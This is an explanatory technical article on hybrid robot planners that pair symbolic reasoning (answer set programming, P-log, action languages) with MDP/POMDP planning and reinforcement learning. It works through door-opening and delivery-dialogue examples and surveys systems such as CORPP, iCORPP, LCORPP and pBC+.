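# Hybrid planners that combine symbolic reasoning with reinforcement learning or MDP planning

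## Rule-based planning, learning from reward, and why they are combined

Hybrid planners are decision-making systems, mostly for robots and simulated agents, that combine two ways of choosing actions. One part, the symbolic layer, reasons with explicit rules about objects, actions and goals, such as the rule that a robot must face a door before opening it. The other part works closer to the physical world and compares actions by their long-run reward. It is a learner if it estimates that reward by trial and error, which is reinforcement learning, and a low-level planner if it computes the reward from a known model. The symbolic layer narrows what the other part has to consider, so a robot running an errand in an office building does not have to try every door on the floor.

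The idea dates from about 1998, when Malcolm Ryan and Mark Pendrith published RL-TOPS. In that system, a planner produced a single plan that determined which low-level behaviour ran at each moment (Leonetti, Iocchi and Stone, *A Synthesis of Automated Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Efficient, Robust Decision-Making*, 2016). Many later systems use rules written in answer set programming (ASP), a logic-based programming language, or in an action language, a notation for stating when actions are possible and what they change. *Answer-Set-Programming-based Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (Bankosegger, Eiter and Oetsch, 2026) used ASP rules to group the states of two test problems, and the learner then found good policies from significantly fewer trials than it needed without the rules.

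### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an agent that acts step by step in an uncertain world. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set $S$ of states, a set $A$ of actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ giving the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$ giving the expected immediate reward. The process is called "Markov" because the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

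A policy assigns an action to each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect from there onward, with a reward that arrives $k$ steps later multiplied by $\gamma^k$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and tasks that always come to an end can use $\gamma = 1$. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total for taking action $a$ first and following the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, the two quantities satisfy the Bellman equations:

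$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s'), \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

The value of a state is the value of its best action, and the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it may lead to.

Suppose a delivery robot without arms stands at a closed door. It can ask passers-by to open the door, which takes 30 seconds and works with probability $p$, and going through then takes 10 seconds. Or it can take a detour of 60 seconds. Let the reward be minus the time spent, with $\gamma = 1$. The detour has the value −60. Asking has the value $-30 - 10p + (1-p)V^*$, where $V^*$ is the value of the best choice at the closed door, because a failed request leaves the robot where it was. At $p = 0.5$ asking has the value −65, so the detour is better. At $p = 0.8$ asking has the value −47.5 and is better. The two options are equal at $p = 0.6$,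 so the right choice depends on $p$, which a rule such as "asking opens the door" does not include.

A low-level planner that has $T$ and $R$ can solve the equations by value iteration. It starts with the value 0 in every state, computes the right-hand sides, uses the results as the new values, and repeats until the values barely change. Kaelbling and colleagues show that if the planner stops early, once no value changes by more than $\delta$ in a pass, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most $2\delta\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ in any state. But every pass visits every state and every action, and the number of states grows very fast. Twenty doors, each open or closed, make about a million combinations, not counting the robot's position.

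### Q-learning and exploration

Usually nobody knows $T$ and $R$. Q-learning, a classic reinforcement learning algorithm, estimates the action values directly from experience. After each action $A_t$ in state $S_t$, the learner observes a reward $R_{t+1}$ and a new state $S_{t+1}$, and corrects its estimate:

$$Q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(S_t,A_t) + \alpha\,U, \qquad U = R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1},a)$$

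Here $U$ is a new estimate based on one more step of experience, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far the update moves the old estimate towards it. Suppose the robot at the door starts with both estimates at 0 and $\alpha = 0.2$. It asks, but nobody comes and the door stays closed. The reward is −30, so the estimate for asking falls to −6. The robot then takes the detour, and the estimate for the detour falls to −12. After many such attempts, both estimates settle near their true values, though the robot never estimates $p$. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) classes Q-learning as model-free for this reason. Q-learning is also off-policy, meaning that its estimates refer to the best policy, whatever the learner does while gathering experience.

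How a learner chooses actions during training strongly affects how fast it learns. If it always takes the action with the highest estimated value, it may never find out that another is better. The common remedy is ε-greedy exploration: with probability $1-\varepsilon$ the learner takes the action with the highest estimate, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it takes a random one. With a table of values and suitably shrinking step sizes, Q-learning converges to the true action values with probability 1, provided that the learner keeps trying every action in every state. Learning is slow because of these repeated trials. Random exploration also does badly when a better route begins with a long run of moves that have low estimates. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and four possible moves, the learner has a 1 in 20 chance of making a particular low-estimate move, and about a 4 in 100 billion chance of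 making eight such moves in a row.

### When the agent cannot see the state

An MDP presupposes that the agent can observe its state exactly. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) drops this. It adds a set of possible observations and a function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The agent then acts on a belief state $b$, a probability distribution over the states, and updates it after every step by Bayes' rule:

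$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the probability of reaching each state, given the old belief and the action. The factor $O$ weights that probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues show how a robot's belief about its position changes as it moves along a corridor of four squares with the goal in square 3. Only the goal looks different from the other squares. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a robot that bumps into the end of the corridor stays put. The robot is equally likely to start in square 1, 2 or 4. It moves east and does not see the goal. The move alone gives the four squares probabilities of 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. The observation rules out square 3, and scaling the rest to sum to 1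 gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east without seeing the goal, the probability of square 4 rises to 0.736, even though squares 1, 2 and 4 look the same.

Because the policy depends on the belief, an action can be worth taking solely for the information it provides. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, illustrate this with a textbook problem. A tiger (reward −100) is behind one of two doors and a treasure (reward 10) is behind the other. Listening has a reward of −1 and gives the right answer 85% of the time. After one listen, opening the door more likely to have the treasure has an expected reward of −6.5, so listening again is better. After two listens that agree, the probability that the treasure is behind that door is about 0.97, and opening it has an expected reward of about 6.7.

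Solving a POMDP exactly can take a lot of computation. Exact methods represent the value of every possible belief with a set of linear functions. In the worst case, each step of lookahead increases the size of this set from $n$ to $|A|\,n^{|O|}$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|O|$ the number of observations. The tiger problem has three actions and two observations, so the set can grow from 3 functions to 27, then 2,187, then more than 14 million, unless the solver prunes the useless ones. According to Lauri and colleagues, exact methods can handle problems with up to a few dozen states. Approximate methods can handle much larger problems, but this growth explains why a system such as REBA, a robot architecture that plans in ASP, solves only a small POMDP for each planned action.

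### A small answer set program

ASP approaches the same door from the other side: it starts from what a person can write down in advance. A program consists of rules of the form `head :- body`, with the meaning that the head holds if everything in the body holds. A rule without a body is a fact. A rule without a head is a constraint, and it excludes every solution in which its body holds. The sign `-` marks an atom as definitely false, while `not` means only that nothing in the program supports the atom. Here is a complete program for a robot that faces a door `d` and wants to be inside the room within two steps:

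```
step(0..1).   door(d).
facing(d,0).                                  % fact
open(D,0) :- door(D), not -open(D,0).         % default

{openDoor(D,T); goThrough(D,T)} 1 :- door(D), step(T).   % choice

:- openDoor(D,T),  not facing(D,T).           % preconditions
:- goThrough(D,T), not facing(D,T).
:- goThrough(D,T), not open(D,T).

open(D,T+1)    :- openDoor(D,T).              % effects
inside(T+1)    :- goThrough(D,T).
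-facing(D,T+1) :- goThrough(D,T).

facing(D,T+1) :- facing(D,T), not -facing(D,T+1), step(T).  % inertia
open(D,T+1)   :- open(D,T),   not -open(D,T+1),   step(T).
inside(T+1)   :- inside(T), step(T).

:- not inside(2).                             % goal
```

The last argument of `facing`, `open` and `inside` is the time. Properties like these, which can change over time, are called fluents. The choice rule allows at most one action at each step. The first constraint excludes any solution in which the robot opens a door it is not facing, which makes `facing` a precondition of `openDoor`. The effect rules state what is true one step after an action, and the inertia rules carry everything else forward unless something contradicts it. The rule for `open(D,0)` is a default, so a door is open at the start unless the program contains evidence that it is closed.

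Before solving, the system replaces the variables with every possible constant, which is called grounding. Here `D` can only be `d` and `T` can only be 0 or 1, so the first constraint becomes two ground rules. With 20 doors and 10 steps, it would become 200 ground rules.

A solution is an answer set, as defined by Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz in 1988. For rules without choices, a candidate set of atoms is tested by deleting every ground rule that contains `not q` for some `q` in the candidate, then removing the remaining `not` conditions from the other rules. The candidate is an answer set if it is the smallest set that satisfies the rules that are left. For example, if the program contains only the fact `door(d)` and the default, the candidate {`door(d)`, `open(d,0)`} passes because the default reduces to `open(d,0) :- door(d)`, and the smallest set that satisfies both this rule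 and the fact is the candidate itself. The candidate {`door(d)`} fails because the same reduced rule forces `open(d,0)` into the set.

For the whole program there are nine ways to fill two steps with `openDoor`, `goThrough` or no action. Four of them never take the robot inside and violate the goal constraint. Two more have it go through at step 0 and then act on a door that it no longer faces. Three answer sets remain. All of them contain `step(0)`, `step(1)`, `door(d)`, `facing(d,0)` and `open(d,0)`, together with these atoms:

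| Action at step 0 | Action at step 1 | Fluents at time 1 | Fluents at time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `goThrough(d,0)` | none | `open(d,1)`, `inside(1)`, `-facing(d,1)` | `open(d,2)`, `inside(2)` |
| none | `goThrough(d,1)` | `open(d,1)`, `facing(d,1)` | `open(d,2)`, `inside(2)`, `-facing(d,2)` |
| `openDoor(d,0)` | `goThrough(d,1)` | `open(d,1)`, `facing(d,1)` | `open(d,2)`, `inside(2)`, `-facing(d,2)` |

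Each row is a plan, with its actions in order and the course of events they produce. In their survey *Answer Set Planning*, Son, Pontelli and colleagues (2022) state the general theorem that the answer sets of such a translation correspond to the courses of events that reach the goal. The third plan wastes its first step, since the robot opens a door that is already open by default. The shortest plan appears when the program allows a single step. Solvers find shortest plans by raising the number of steps until an answer set exists.

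If we now add the fact `-open(d,0)`, which says the door is closed, the default no longer applies and only the plan `openDoor`, `goThrough` remains. An earlier conclusion has been withdrawn because we added a fact, which cannot happen in classical logic. There, "all doors are open" and "this door is closed" contradict each other, and everything follows from a contradiction. Leonetti and colleagues chose ASP partly because defaults keep the rules short and let a robot plan on optimistic assumptions. They also needed every plan up to a given length, which their solver, clingo, can return and most planners cannot.

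### The same action in an action language

Much of the door program is machinery that every planning problem shares. Action languages leave it out. In the language B, opening the door takes two laws, and in its relative BC it takes three:

```
B:   executable(openDoor(d), {facing(d)})
     causes(openDoor(d), open(d), {})

BC:  nonexecutable openDoor(d) if ~facing(d)
     openDoor(d) causes open(d)
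     inertial open(d)
```

The empty braces in B mean that the effect has no further condition. A translator turns the `executable` law into a rule that derives when the action is possible, and the `causes` law into an effect rule. The same ASP rules handle action choice, inertia and precondition checks for every problem. In BC, the modeler states inertia separately for each fluent, and a `default` law gives a fluent its normal value.

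Both languages also have laws for indirect effects. The survey by Son and colleagues uses the example of a suitcase that is unlocked exactly when both of its latches are up. The law for opening a latch mentions only that latch. If one latch is already up and the robot opens the other, the suitcase becomes unlocked through a separate law that connects the latches to the lock. Such laws can also allow more than one outcome, in which case an answer set shows only one of them. Son and colleagues therefore call a plan "optimistic" if it reaches the goal in at least one possible course of events. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the usual input format for planning software, can express much of the same content.

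### Connecting symbols to the low level

Neither language mentions coordinates or camera images, so a function $o$, called the state mapping, assigns a symbolic state $o(s)$ to each low-level state $s$. On the office robots of Leonetti and colleagues, a software module uses the robot's coordinates and a map to determine which room it is in, which door it is beside and whether it is facing that door. Many positions share one symbolic state. Any action that the rules allow in $o(s)$ must be possible in $s$. If `facing(d)` were true at a spot from which the robot cannot reach the doorway, the plan would be logically correct but the robot could not carry it out. For video games, *SDRL* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) assumes a pretrained vision module that can decide whether a given symbolic property holds in an image.

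A planned action such as `goThrough(d)` may also take hundreds of motor commands. Reinforcement learning represents such an extended action as an option, which consists of a set of states in which it can start, a policy that runs while it lasts, and a condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. The precondition in the action law for `goThrough` specifies where the option can start, and the effect specifies where it should stop. The rules leave out the policy in between, which is how to steer through a narrow doorway, and a learner can supply it.

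### Why the two are paired

The quality of a plan depends on the accuracy of the planner's model. Leonetti and colleagues showed this with a robot in a simulation of their own office building. Like the robot in the example, it could not open doors, so `openDoor` displayed a request for help on its screen and failed after 30 seconds if nobody came. Nobody ever came in the simulator, and each time the robot replanned, the shortest plan was still to open the door in front of it. The door program has the same flaw, because with `-open(d,0)` added, it yields `openDoor` every time, however often the request fails. In the first phase of the experiment, one of the robot's two shortest plans took about 93 seconds, and the other left it waiting until the five-minute limit. The robot picked between them at random, and earlier results did not change the odds.

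A learner does not get stuck like this, because each failed request lowers the estimated value of asking until another action's estimate is higher. But it needs a lot of experience. In the same building, a learner without rules ran for 48 hours, or about 120 hours of simulated time, without finishing the first phase of 200 episodes. From any corridor it could approach more than 20 doors, and it had no basis for choosing among them.

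The 48-hour figure comes from one building and one simple learner that kept its values in a table, so it does not measure how long a neural network would need. Neural networks have not removed the difficulty, however. Lyu and colleagues noted in 2018 that deep reinforcement learning took millions of samples and still failed on games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must complete a long chain of steps before any reward arrives. Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same weakness in tasks with distant, rare rewards and many subgoals. In one of their test problems, which also involves a door, the agent must find a key of the right colour, unlock the door and reach a goal square, and it gets no reward until the end.

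The two methods make largely different errors. The rules supply the order of events, such as getting the key before opening the door, which random exploration takes longest to find. Experience supplies the probabilities and costs, which people find hardest to write down. A rough model can then be enough, because the learner corrects the choices that the model leaves open. The case for combining them also assumes, as Lyu and colleagues state explicitly, that an expert can write down the coarse dynamics of a problem fairly easily and that perception software can recognise the objects in it. Where experience is quick to gather, as in a fast simulator, or where nobody can say what the relevant objects are, writing the rules may take more effort than it saves.

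### Where rules can act

A symbolic layer can define the states that appear in the Q-learning update and the Bellman equations, and sometimes the transition probabilities. Three blocks on a table, for example, can be arranged in 13 ways. An abstraction that Bankosegger and colleagues use as an example groups these into three symbolic states: all blocks on the table, a tower of two, and a tower of three. The learner then keeps values for three states instead of 13 and can treat all two-block towers alike.

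Rules can also reduce the set of actions to maximize over. A partial policy specifies the allowed actions in each state, and the learner chooses among them. The resulting smaller problem is a reduced MDP. Leonetti and colleagues' DARLING system builds its partial policy by merging many plans. The symbolic layer can instead divide the task without restricting the primitive actions, so that each planned action becomes a subtask with its own option or small POMDP.

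Lastly, rules can express a preference. Veronese and colleagues use rules such as "pick up a key if it has the same colour as a door" to make some actions more likely during exploration and raise their estimated values, but all other actions stay available.

The difference between removing an action and discouraging it matters in all of these designs. Removal is a hard restriction that experience cannot undo, while a preference is soft guidance that the learner can override. Suppose the rule designer sees that few people pass the closed door and removes the action of asking for help. The robot then avoids every 30-second failure and takes the detour from the first day. But if the corridor later fills with helpful people and $p$ rises to 0.8, the robot will lose an average of 12.5 seconds per visit, because it never asks and so never discovers the change. If the rules only expressed a preference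 for the detour, the robot would still ask occasionally and lose 30 seconds on each unanswered request.

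## Using a logic program to define the states and probabilities

An answer set of the door program contains a plan and the course of events it produces, which together provide most of an MDP. The fluents that are true at one time step form a state, and each action leads from one state to the next. The three fluents (facing the door, door open, robot inside) have eight possible combinations. If the door starts closed, the only remaining plan passes through three of these combinations: facing a closed door, facing an open door, and inside. A learner that works on these three states doesn't need to estimate values for the other five. The program has no probabilities, but they can come from experience, or the modeler can write them into the rules.

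### States taken from plans

*Answer Set Programming for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Ferreira, Bianchi and colleagues, 2017) uses a logic program to define an MDP's states, actions and transitions, but relies on experience instead of specified probabilities. In its method, ASP(RL), a person describes the task in BC+, an action language descended from BC, and software translates the description into ASP. The solver returns plans that lead from a start state to a goal state. The reduced MDP contains every state, action and transition that occurs in at least one of these plans. Q-learning or SARSA, a variant that updates its estimates with the action the learner takes next, then runs on the reduced MDP. For an action with several possible outcomes, a choice rule lists the outcomes without their probabilities. For example, `1 {s1; s2; s3} 1 :- s0, a.` means that action `a` in state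 `s0` leads to exactly one of the three states.

The method is for non-stationary problems, in which the environment changes during learning, such as when an accident closes a road. After a change, someone adds the new facts to the program and the solver runs again. The method then removes state-action pairs that no longer occur in any plan from the table of values, adds the new pairs, and keeps the learned values for the rest.

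Ferreira and colleagues tested ASP(RL) on a 10-by-10 grid. A move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and to each side 10% of the time. The reward was 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for falling into a hole, and −1 for every other step. The grid was empty for 5,000 episodes and then changed to one of three maps with walls and holes. On the empty grid, ASP(RL) did no better than the plain learners because the rules excluded almost nothing. When the grid changed to a map with two walls and two holes, ASP(RL) recovered faster than they did. On a more cluttered map, it collected more reward but needed as many steps. On a map with a single shortest route, it found that route quickly, while the plain learners improved slowly.

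Ferreira and colleagues attribute the faster recovery to the values carried over from the old map. A plain learner can also keep its table, so the experiment does not show how much the rules contributed. They also argue that the best policy in the reduced MDP is the best in the full one. Their proof assumes that the plans include every feasible solution. If the solver returns only the shortest plans, a longer route that avoids the holes may be missing.

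### States added as the agent meets them

In ASP(RL), a person had to type each change into the program. *A method for the online construction of the set of states* (Ferreira, Bianchi and colleagues, 2017) lets the agent write the rules instead. The online version, oASP(MDP), starts with a list of actions and no states. Suppose the agent is in an unknown state `s0`, tries to go up and arrives in `s1`. It adds the rule `1 {s1} 1 :- s0, goUp.` If the same action later sends it sideways into `s2`, the rule becomes `1 {s1; s2} 1 :- s0, goUp.` The answer sets of these rules are the transitions seen so far, which determine the entries in the table of action values. Q-learning fills in the values as usual.

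The table omits cells that the agent cannot reach. If walls occupy a quarter of a 10 by 10 grid, at most 75 cells remain, so the table has at most 300 entries instead of 400.

In one test, walls covered none of the grid at first, 10% of it from episode 1,000 and 25% from episode 2,000. The returns of Q-learning fell to their starting level at each change, while those of oASP(MDP) did not fall. In another test, walls covered 25% of the grid throughout and the chance that a move went as intended rose from 50% to 75% and then to 90%. oASP(MDP) again adapted faster. However, Ferreira and colleagues restarted Q-learning from scratch at every change, so these results mostly measure the benefit of keeping old values. In the first test, the agent had tried every action in every reachable state within about ten episodes, after which it learned the same values as ordinary Q-learning. Rules that record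 experience also cannot include a hole until the agent has fallen into it, whereas rules written by a person can.

### P-log: probabilities inside the rules

P-log is an extension of ASP that Baral, Gelfond and Rushton published in 2009. It adds two kinds of statement:

```
random(req_item(P)).
pr(req_item(P) = coffee | curr_time = morning) = 0.8.
```

The first statement treats the item requested by person `P` as a random choice. The second sets the probability that this item is coffee to 0.8 in the morning. Values without a stated probability share the remainder equally. Each answer set is a possible world. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its random choices, scaled so that the probabilities of all worlds sum to 1.

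P-log has two operators for adding information. `obs` removes the worlds that are inconsistent with an observation. `do` adds a fact before the solver computes the worlds, so it can also create new ones. For example, if the robot learns that Bob has paid for its service, adding this fact with `do` creates worlds in which Bob is the customer.

P-log can calculate how likely a state is, but it cannot find the policy with the best long-run reward. The systems below use P-log to set up an MDP or POMDP, and a low-level planner then chooses the actions.

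### CORPP: a starting belief for a dialogue

*CORPP* (Zhang and Stone, 2015) applies P-log to a robot that takes delivery orders by voice. An order consists of an item, a room and a person. The robot often mishears, so it maintains a belief state.

With two items, four rooms and five people, there are 40 possible orders. The rules allow orders only from professors who have paid and students who have registered, and by default nobody has done either. The robot knows that the professors Alice and Bob have paid and that the student Dan has registered. It has no payment record for Carol, a professor, and no registration for Erin, a student, so the defaults exclude both. That leaves three people and 24 possible orders.

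The probabilistic rules make some of the 24 orders more likely than others. One rule gives coffee a probability of 0.8 in the morning, and another gives a 0.8 probability that people want the delivery at their own workplace. In the morning, the order "coffee for Alice, to Alice's office" therefore has a probability of 1/3 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.21. If all the orders were equally likely, its probability would be about 0.04.

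These probabilities become the initial belief of a POMDP whose states are the possible orders plus one terminal state. The reward is −1 for an open question such as "Which room?", −2 for a yes-or-no question, 50 for a correct delivery and −100 for a wrong one. The policy keeps asking questions until the expected benefit of another question is smaller than its penalty. The time of day is not modeled in the POMDP and affects only the initial belief.

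Zhang and Stone simulated at least 10,000 dialogues for each result. With the POMDP alone and all orders equally likely at the start, the robot identified over 90% of orders at an average cost of 14.3. A fixed script of yes-or-no questions had a cost of about 44 for similar accuracy. Adding the logical rules lowered the POMDP's cost to 10.5 without reducing accuracy, and adding the probabilistic rules gave the best results overall. But using the rules to choose the most likely order without asking any questions was right only 19.3% of the time.

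They also ran the system with a clock that was always wrong. Accuracy fell significantly when the penalty for a wrong delivery was small, but when the penalty was large, the robot asked more questions and accuracy recovered. An initial belief is soft guidance because later answers can outweigh it, whereas the exclusion of Carol and Erin is a hard restriction. If the database is out of date and Carol has paid, no answer she gives can restore her order to the state space.

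### iCORPP: transition probabilities from the same rules

In CORPP, a person writes the transition probabilities and rewards by hand, and they stay fixed. In their 2017 conference paper *Dynamically Constructed (PO)MDPs for Adaptive Robot Planning*, Zhang, Khandelwal and Stone moved the transition probabilities into the P-log program too. Their system, iCORPP, distinguishes endogenous from exogenous attributes. The robot wants to change or find out endogenous attributes, such as its own position, through its actions. It only observes and adapts to exogenous attributes, such as the weather.

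In the main example, a robot crosses an office floor divided into five rows and six columns. Sunlight near the east-facing windows can blind its laser sensor in the morning, and people can block its way. Two of the rules look like this, with `R` for the row and `C` for the column:

```
sunny(R,C) :- near_window(R,C), not -sunny(R,C),
              curr_time = morning.
pr(next_term = true | curr_row = R, curr_col = C,
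                      sunny(R,C)) = 0.9.
```

The first rule is a default that a cell near a window is sunlit in the morning unless there is evidence against it. Under the second, a robot in a sunlit cell has a 0.9 probability of getting permanently lost, which ends the trip. Under another rule, a move into the next cell succeeds with probability 0.9 if that cell is neither sunlit nor blocked.

iCORPP builds and uses the MDP as follows:

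1. The robot collects the current facts about time, weather and people, and defaults fill in what it cannot observe.
2. The solver computes the possible worlds. Each world, reduced to row, column and whether the trip has ended, becomes a state.
3. For every state, action and next state, P-log computes the transition probability under the current facts.
4. Value iteration finds a policy, using rewards from separate hand-written code: 50 for reaching the goal and −100 for ending the trip anywhere else.
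5. The robot follows the policy. If new facts contradict the worlds from step 2, for instance because clouds have covered the sun, it returns to step 2.

The resulting MDP has 30 positions times 2 values for whether the trip has ended, or 60 states. Zhang and Stone (2020), in *iCORPP*, a longer article on the same system, compare this with an MDP that includes every attribute:

$$N = |Loc| \cdot 2^{2|Loc|} \cdot |Weather| \cdot |Time| \cdot |Term| = 30 \cdot 2^{60} \cdot 5 \cdot 3 \cdot 2 = 900 \cdot 2^{60}$$

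Since 900 is more than $2^9$, $N$ is more than $2^{69}$, or about $10^{21}$. The rules give each of the 30 cells two yes-or-no attributes, whether it is sunlit and whether someone blocks it, which produce the factor $2^{60}$. iCORPP drops these 60 attributes from the state, along with the weather (five values) and the time of day (three values).

The dropped attributes still affect the robot's behaviour because they appear in the conditions of the probability rules. Suppose the shorter of two routes crosses one window cell. On a sunny morning, the robot gets lost there with probability 0.9. If we ignore discounting and failed moves, the short route is worth 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 50 = −85, and the long route is worth 50. If the robot observes that the cell is not sunlit, the default no longer applies and the short route is safe. Both cases have the same 60 states but different transition probabilities.

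The figure of $2^{69}$ overstates the practical saving. An engineer who built an MDP by hand for one particular morning would also leave out the weather and get 60 states. iCORPP's advantage is that one set of rules produces the right 60-state MDP for each set of conditions. But those conditions are fixed in the MDP while the robot plans. The robot cannot plan to wait until the sun has moved, because no state represents a later time of day. Zhang and Stone note this assumption and say that over long periods the robot must keep rerunning the reasoning, which takes extra computation.

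Their navigation experiment simulated an office in the evening, to exclude sunlight, with one person walking slowly near the door of a room. The baseline used a fixed policy for each of four destinations. Between the two places where the walker was most in the way, the average trip took 252 seconds with the fixed policies and 116 seconds with iCORPP. On another affected route it took 193 and 151 seconds. On the four remaining routes the times differed by less than a second. Without stored policies, P-log reasoning took 28% of the total time, solving the MDP less than 1%, and driving 72%. This made iCORPP about as slow as the baseline until it had built up a store of policies to reuse. Zhang and Stone also showed one trial of each method on a real robot on a sunny morning. With the fixed policy, the robot took the short route and got lost in the sunlight, while with iCORPP it took the longer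 route and arrived.

iCORPP also adapted the delivery dialogue to current conditions. In one case, when three items were unavailable, it reduced the POMDP from 37 states and 50 actions to 18 states and 29 actions. Its accuracy and reward rose as more items became unavailable, whereas the fixed POMDP still included every item.

iCORPP also calculates how bad each wrong delivery is. If the order was for room $r$ and the robot goes to room $r'$, the penalty is the full penalty times $1-\lambda$, with

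$$\lambda = \frac{d(r)}{2\,d(r') + d(r)}$$

where $d$ is the distance from the shop. Suppose one room is 10 metres away, another is 20, and the full penalty is 20. Going to the far room by mistake costs 16, and going to the near room by mistake costs 10, so the robot asks more before a long trip. With four items, three rooms and two people, setting these rewards by hand would take 600 numbers. In 100,000 simulated trials, the robot made the fewest wrong deliveries to the most distant room, as intended. The rewards came from separate code, however, because P-log has no built-in notion of reward.

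### LCORPP: a classifier as a source of evidence

A P-log program can also use the output of a neural network, together with the network's error rates. In *Learning and Reasoning for Robot Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Amiri, Shirazi and Zhang (2019) did this for a robot that has to judge whether a passer-by wants to interact with it. Their system, LCORPP, trains a network on people's walking paths and measures how often each of the network's predictions is correct. These frequencies become probability rules, and the network's prediction for a new person becomes a fact.

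In their worked example, a visitor to a classroom building in the afternoon wants help, but the network classifies the visitor as not interested. The program combines this classification with rules about who tends to be where and when, and gives a probability of 0.22 that the person is interested. This is the initial belief of a POMDP in which the robot can approach or greet the person. The robot moves forward and gets a positive reaction, which raises the probability to 0.71. A second step forward raises it to 0.95 and a greeting to 0.98, and the robot correctly reports that the person is interested.

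Amiri and colleagues trained the network on 2,286 paths from a shopping centre, only 63 of which ended in an interaction. In 5,000 simulated trials per method, LCORPP had a higher F1 score than five versions that lacked one or two of its three parts. The F1 score combines how many of the interested people the robot finds with how often it is right when it reports one. When the rules were deliberately misleading, the methods that relied on them without a POMDP fell below 0.4. LCORPP kept a high score because the robot could still test its belief by approaching people. The simulation generated people's identities, times and places from the same knowledge as the accurate rules, so the results with those rules are probably better than a robot would achieve in a real building.

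### pBC+: the whole problem in one description

iCORPP still needs hand-written code to connect the P-log program to the planner and to supply the rewards. Joohyung Lee and Yi Wang took a different starting point in *A Probabilistic Extension of Action Language BC+* (2018). Their language, pBC+, has special constants that stand for chance. In NB, an earlier probabilistic action language, the random variables appear only after the translation into P-log, so the modeler cannot refer to them in the description.

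Wang and Lee (2019), in *Elaboration Tolerant Representation of Markov Decision Process via Decision-Theoretic Extension*, then added rewards. In one of their examples, a robot has to bring three blocks from one room to another. It can stack blocks that are in the same room. Moving a block to the other room costs 1 and succeeds with probability $p$, and any blocks on top move along. With $p = 0.8$, the central laws look roughly like this:

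```
caused Pf_Move = {true: 0.8, false: 0.2}
caused In(b) = r  after Move(b,r) & Pf_Move = true
caused In(b) = r  if OnTopOf(b,b1) & In(b1) = r
reward -1         after Move(b,r)
```

The third law covers stacks of any height because it applies again to each block on top of another. Moving the blocks separately has an expected cost of 3/0.8 = 3.75. If stacking has no cost, stacking them first and then moving the bottom block has an expected cost of 1.25.

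A translator turns the description into LP<sup>MLN</sup>, a form of ASP in which rules have weights. The probability of an answer set is proportional to $e$ raised to the sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies. A chance value with probability $p$ gets the weight $\ln p$, so it contributes a factor of $p$. To find $T(s,a,s')$, the system needs only a program with one time step. It sets the state at time 0 to $s$ and the action to $a$, then adds up the probabilities of the answer sets that have $s'$ at time 1. This requires that at most one action happens at a time and that the chance constants fully determine the next state. Under these conditions, every description defines an MDP, which the system pbcplus2mdp passes to a standard solver.

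*Bridging Commonsense Reasoning and Probabilistic Planning via a Probabilistic Action Language* (Wang, Zhang and Lee, 2019) extends the language to POMDPs by adding laws about what the robot observes. It rebuilds the delivery dialogue from iCORPP, this time with the rewards in the same description. The robot hears the right item 70% of the time. To account for background noise, the modeler makes 70% the default and adds laws that lower it to 60% when there is noise. Adding the single law `caused Noise` then changes the whole POMDP, whereas in a hand-built POMDP someone would have to recalculate the table of observation probabilities.

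The first version of the system, pbcplus2pomdp, took 49 minutes to generate a model with 16 states (two items, two people and two rooms). A version that processes the actions in separate groups took 14 seconds. With 48 states (four items, three people and two rooms), generation took about 3 minutes, but the POMDP solver did not finish within an hour at discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8. At 0.7 it took almost 11 minutes. Automatic generation can also produce more states than necessary. The 48 states are the 24 possible orders, each with the dialogue finished or unfinished, while a hand-built model like the one in CORPP needs only one finished state, for a total of 25.

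Wang and colleagues also compared POMDPs that adapt to conditions with fixed ones. In one test, a customer always wanted a Coke. The reward was 5 for a correct delivery and -5 for a wrong one, but the adaptive POMDP had extra laws that added 15 for a Pepsi and 5 for a coffee, and subtracted another 20 for a burger, so a Pepsi earned more than the Coke. Over 10,000 simulated dialogues, the fixed POMDP delivered the Coke 9,628 times and the adaptive one 9,270 times. The adaptive one earned more reward on average, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its asking fewer questions. Its wrong deliveries were most often a Pepsi and least often a burger.

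### Work from 2025 and 2026

Some recent systems use ASP to choose actions but not to define the states of the MDP. Veronese and colleagues use answer sets that contain the actions available to the learner in the current state. *Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time* (2025) does the same for POMDPs, with rules that also cover how long the effects of events last.

*Automated Generation of MDPs Using Logic Programming and LLMs for Robotic Applications* (Saccon, De Martini et al., 2025) uses a language model to write the logic program that defines the MDP. A user describes a scenario in ordinary language, such as a factory vehicle that has to cross a hall without hitting workers. The model writes the initial state, actions and rewards as rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, and a person checks and corrects them. Starting from the initial state, the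 system applies every possible action to each state it reaches until no new states appear. Storm, a program for analysing probabilistic models, then computes the best policy. In three scenarios with people and robots, the system produced policies that a robot could execute.

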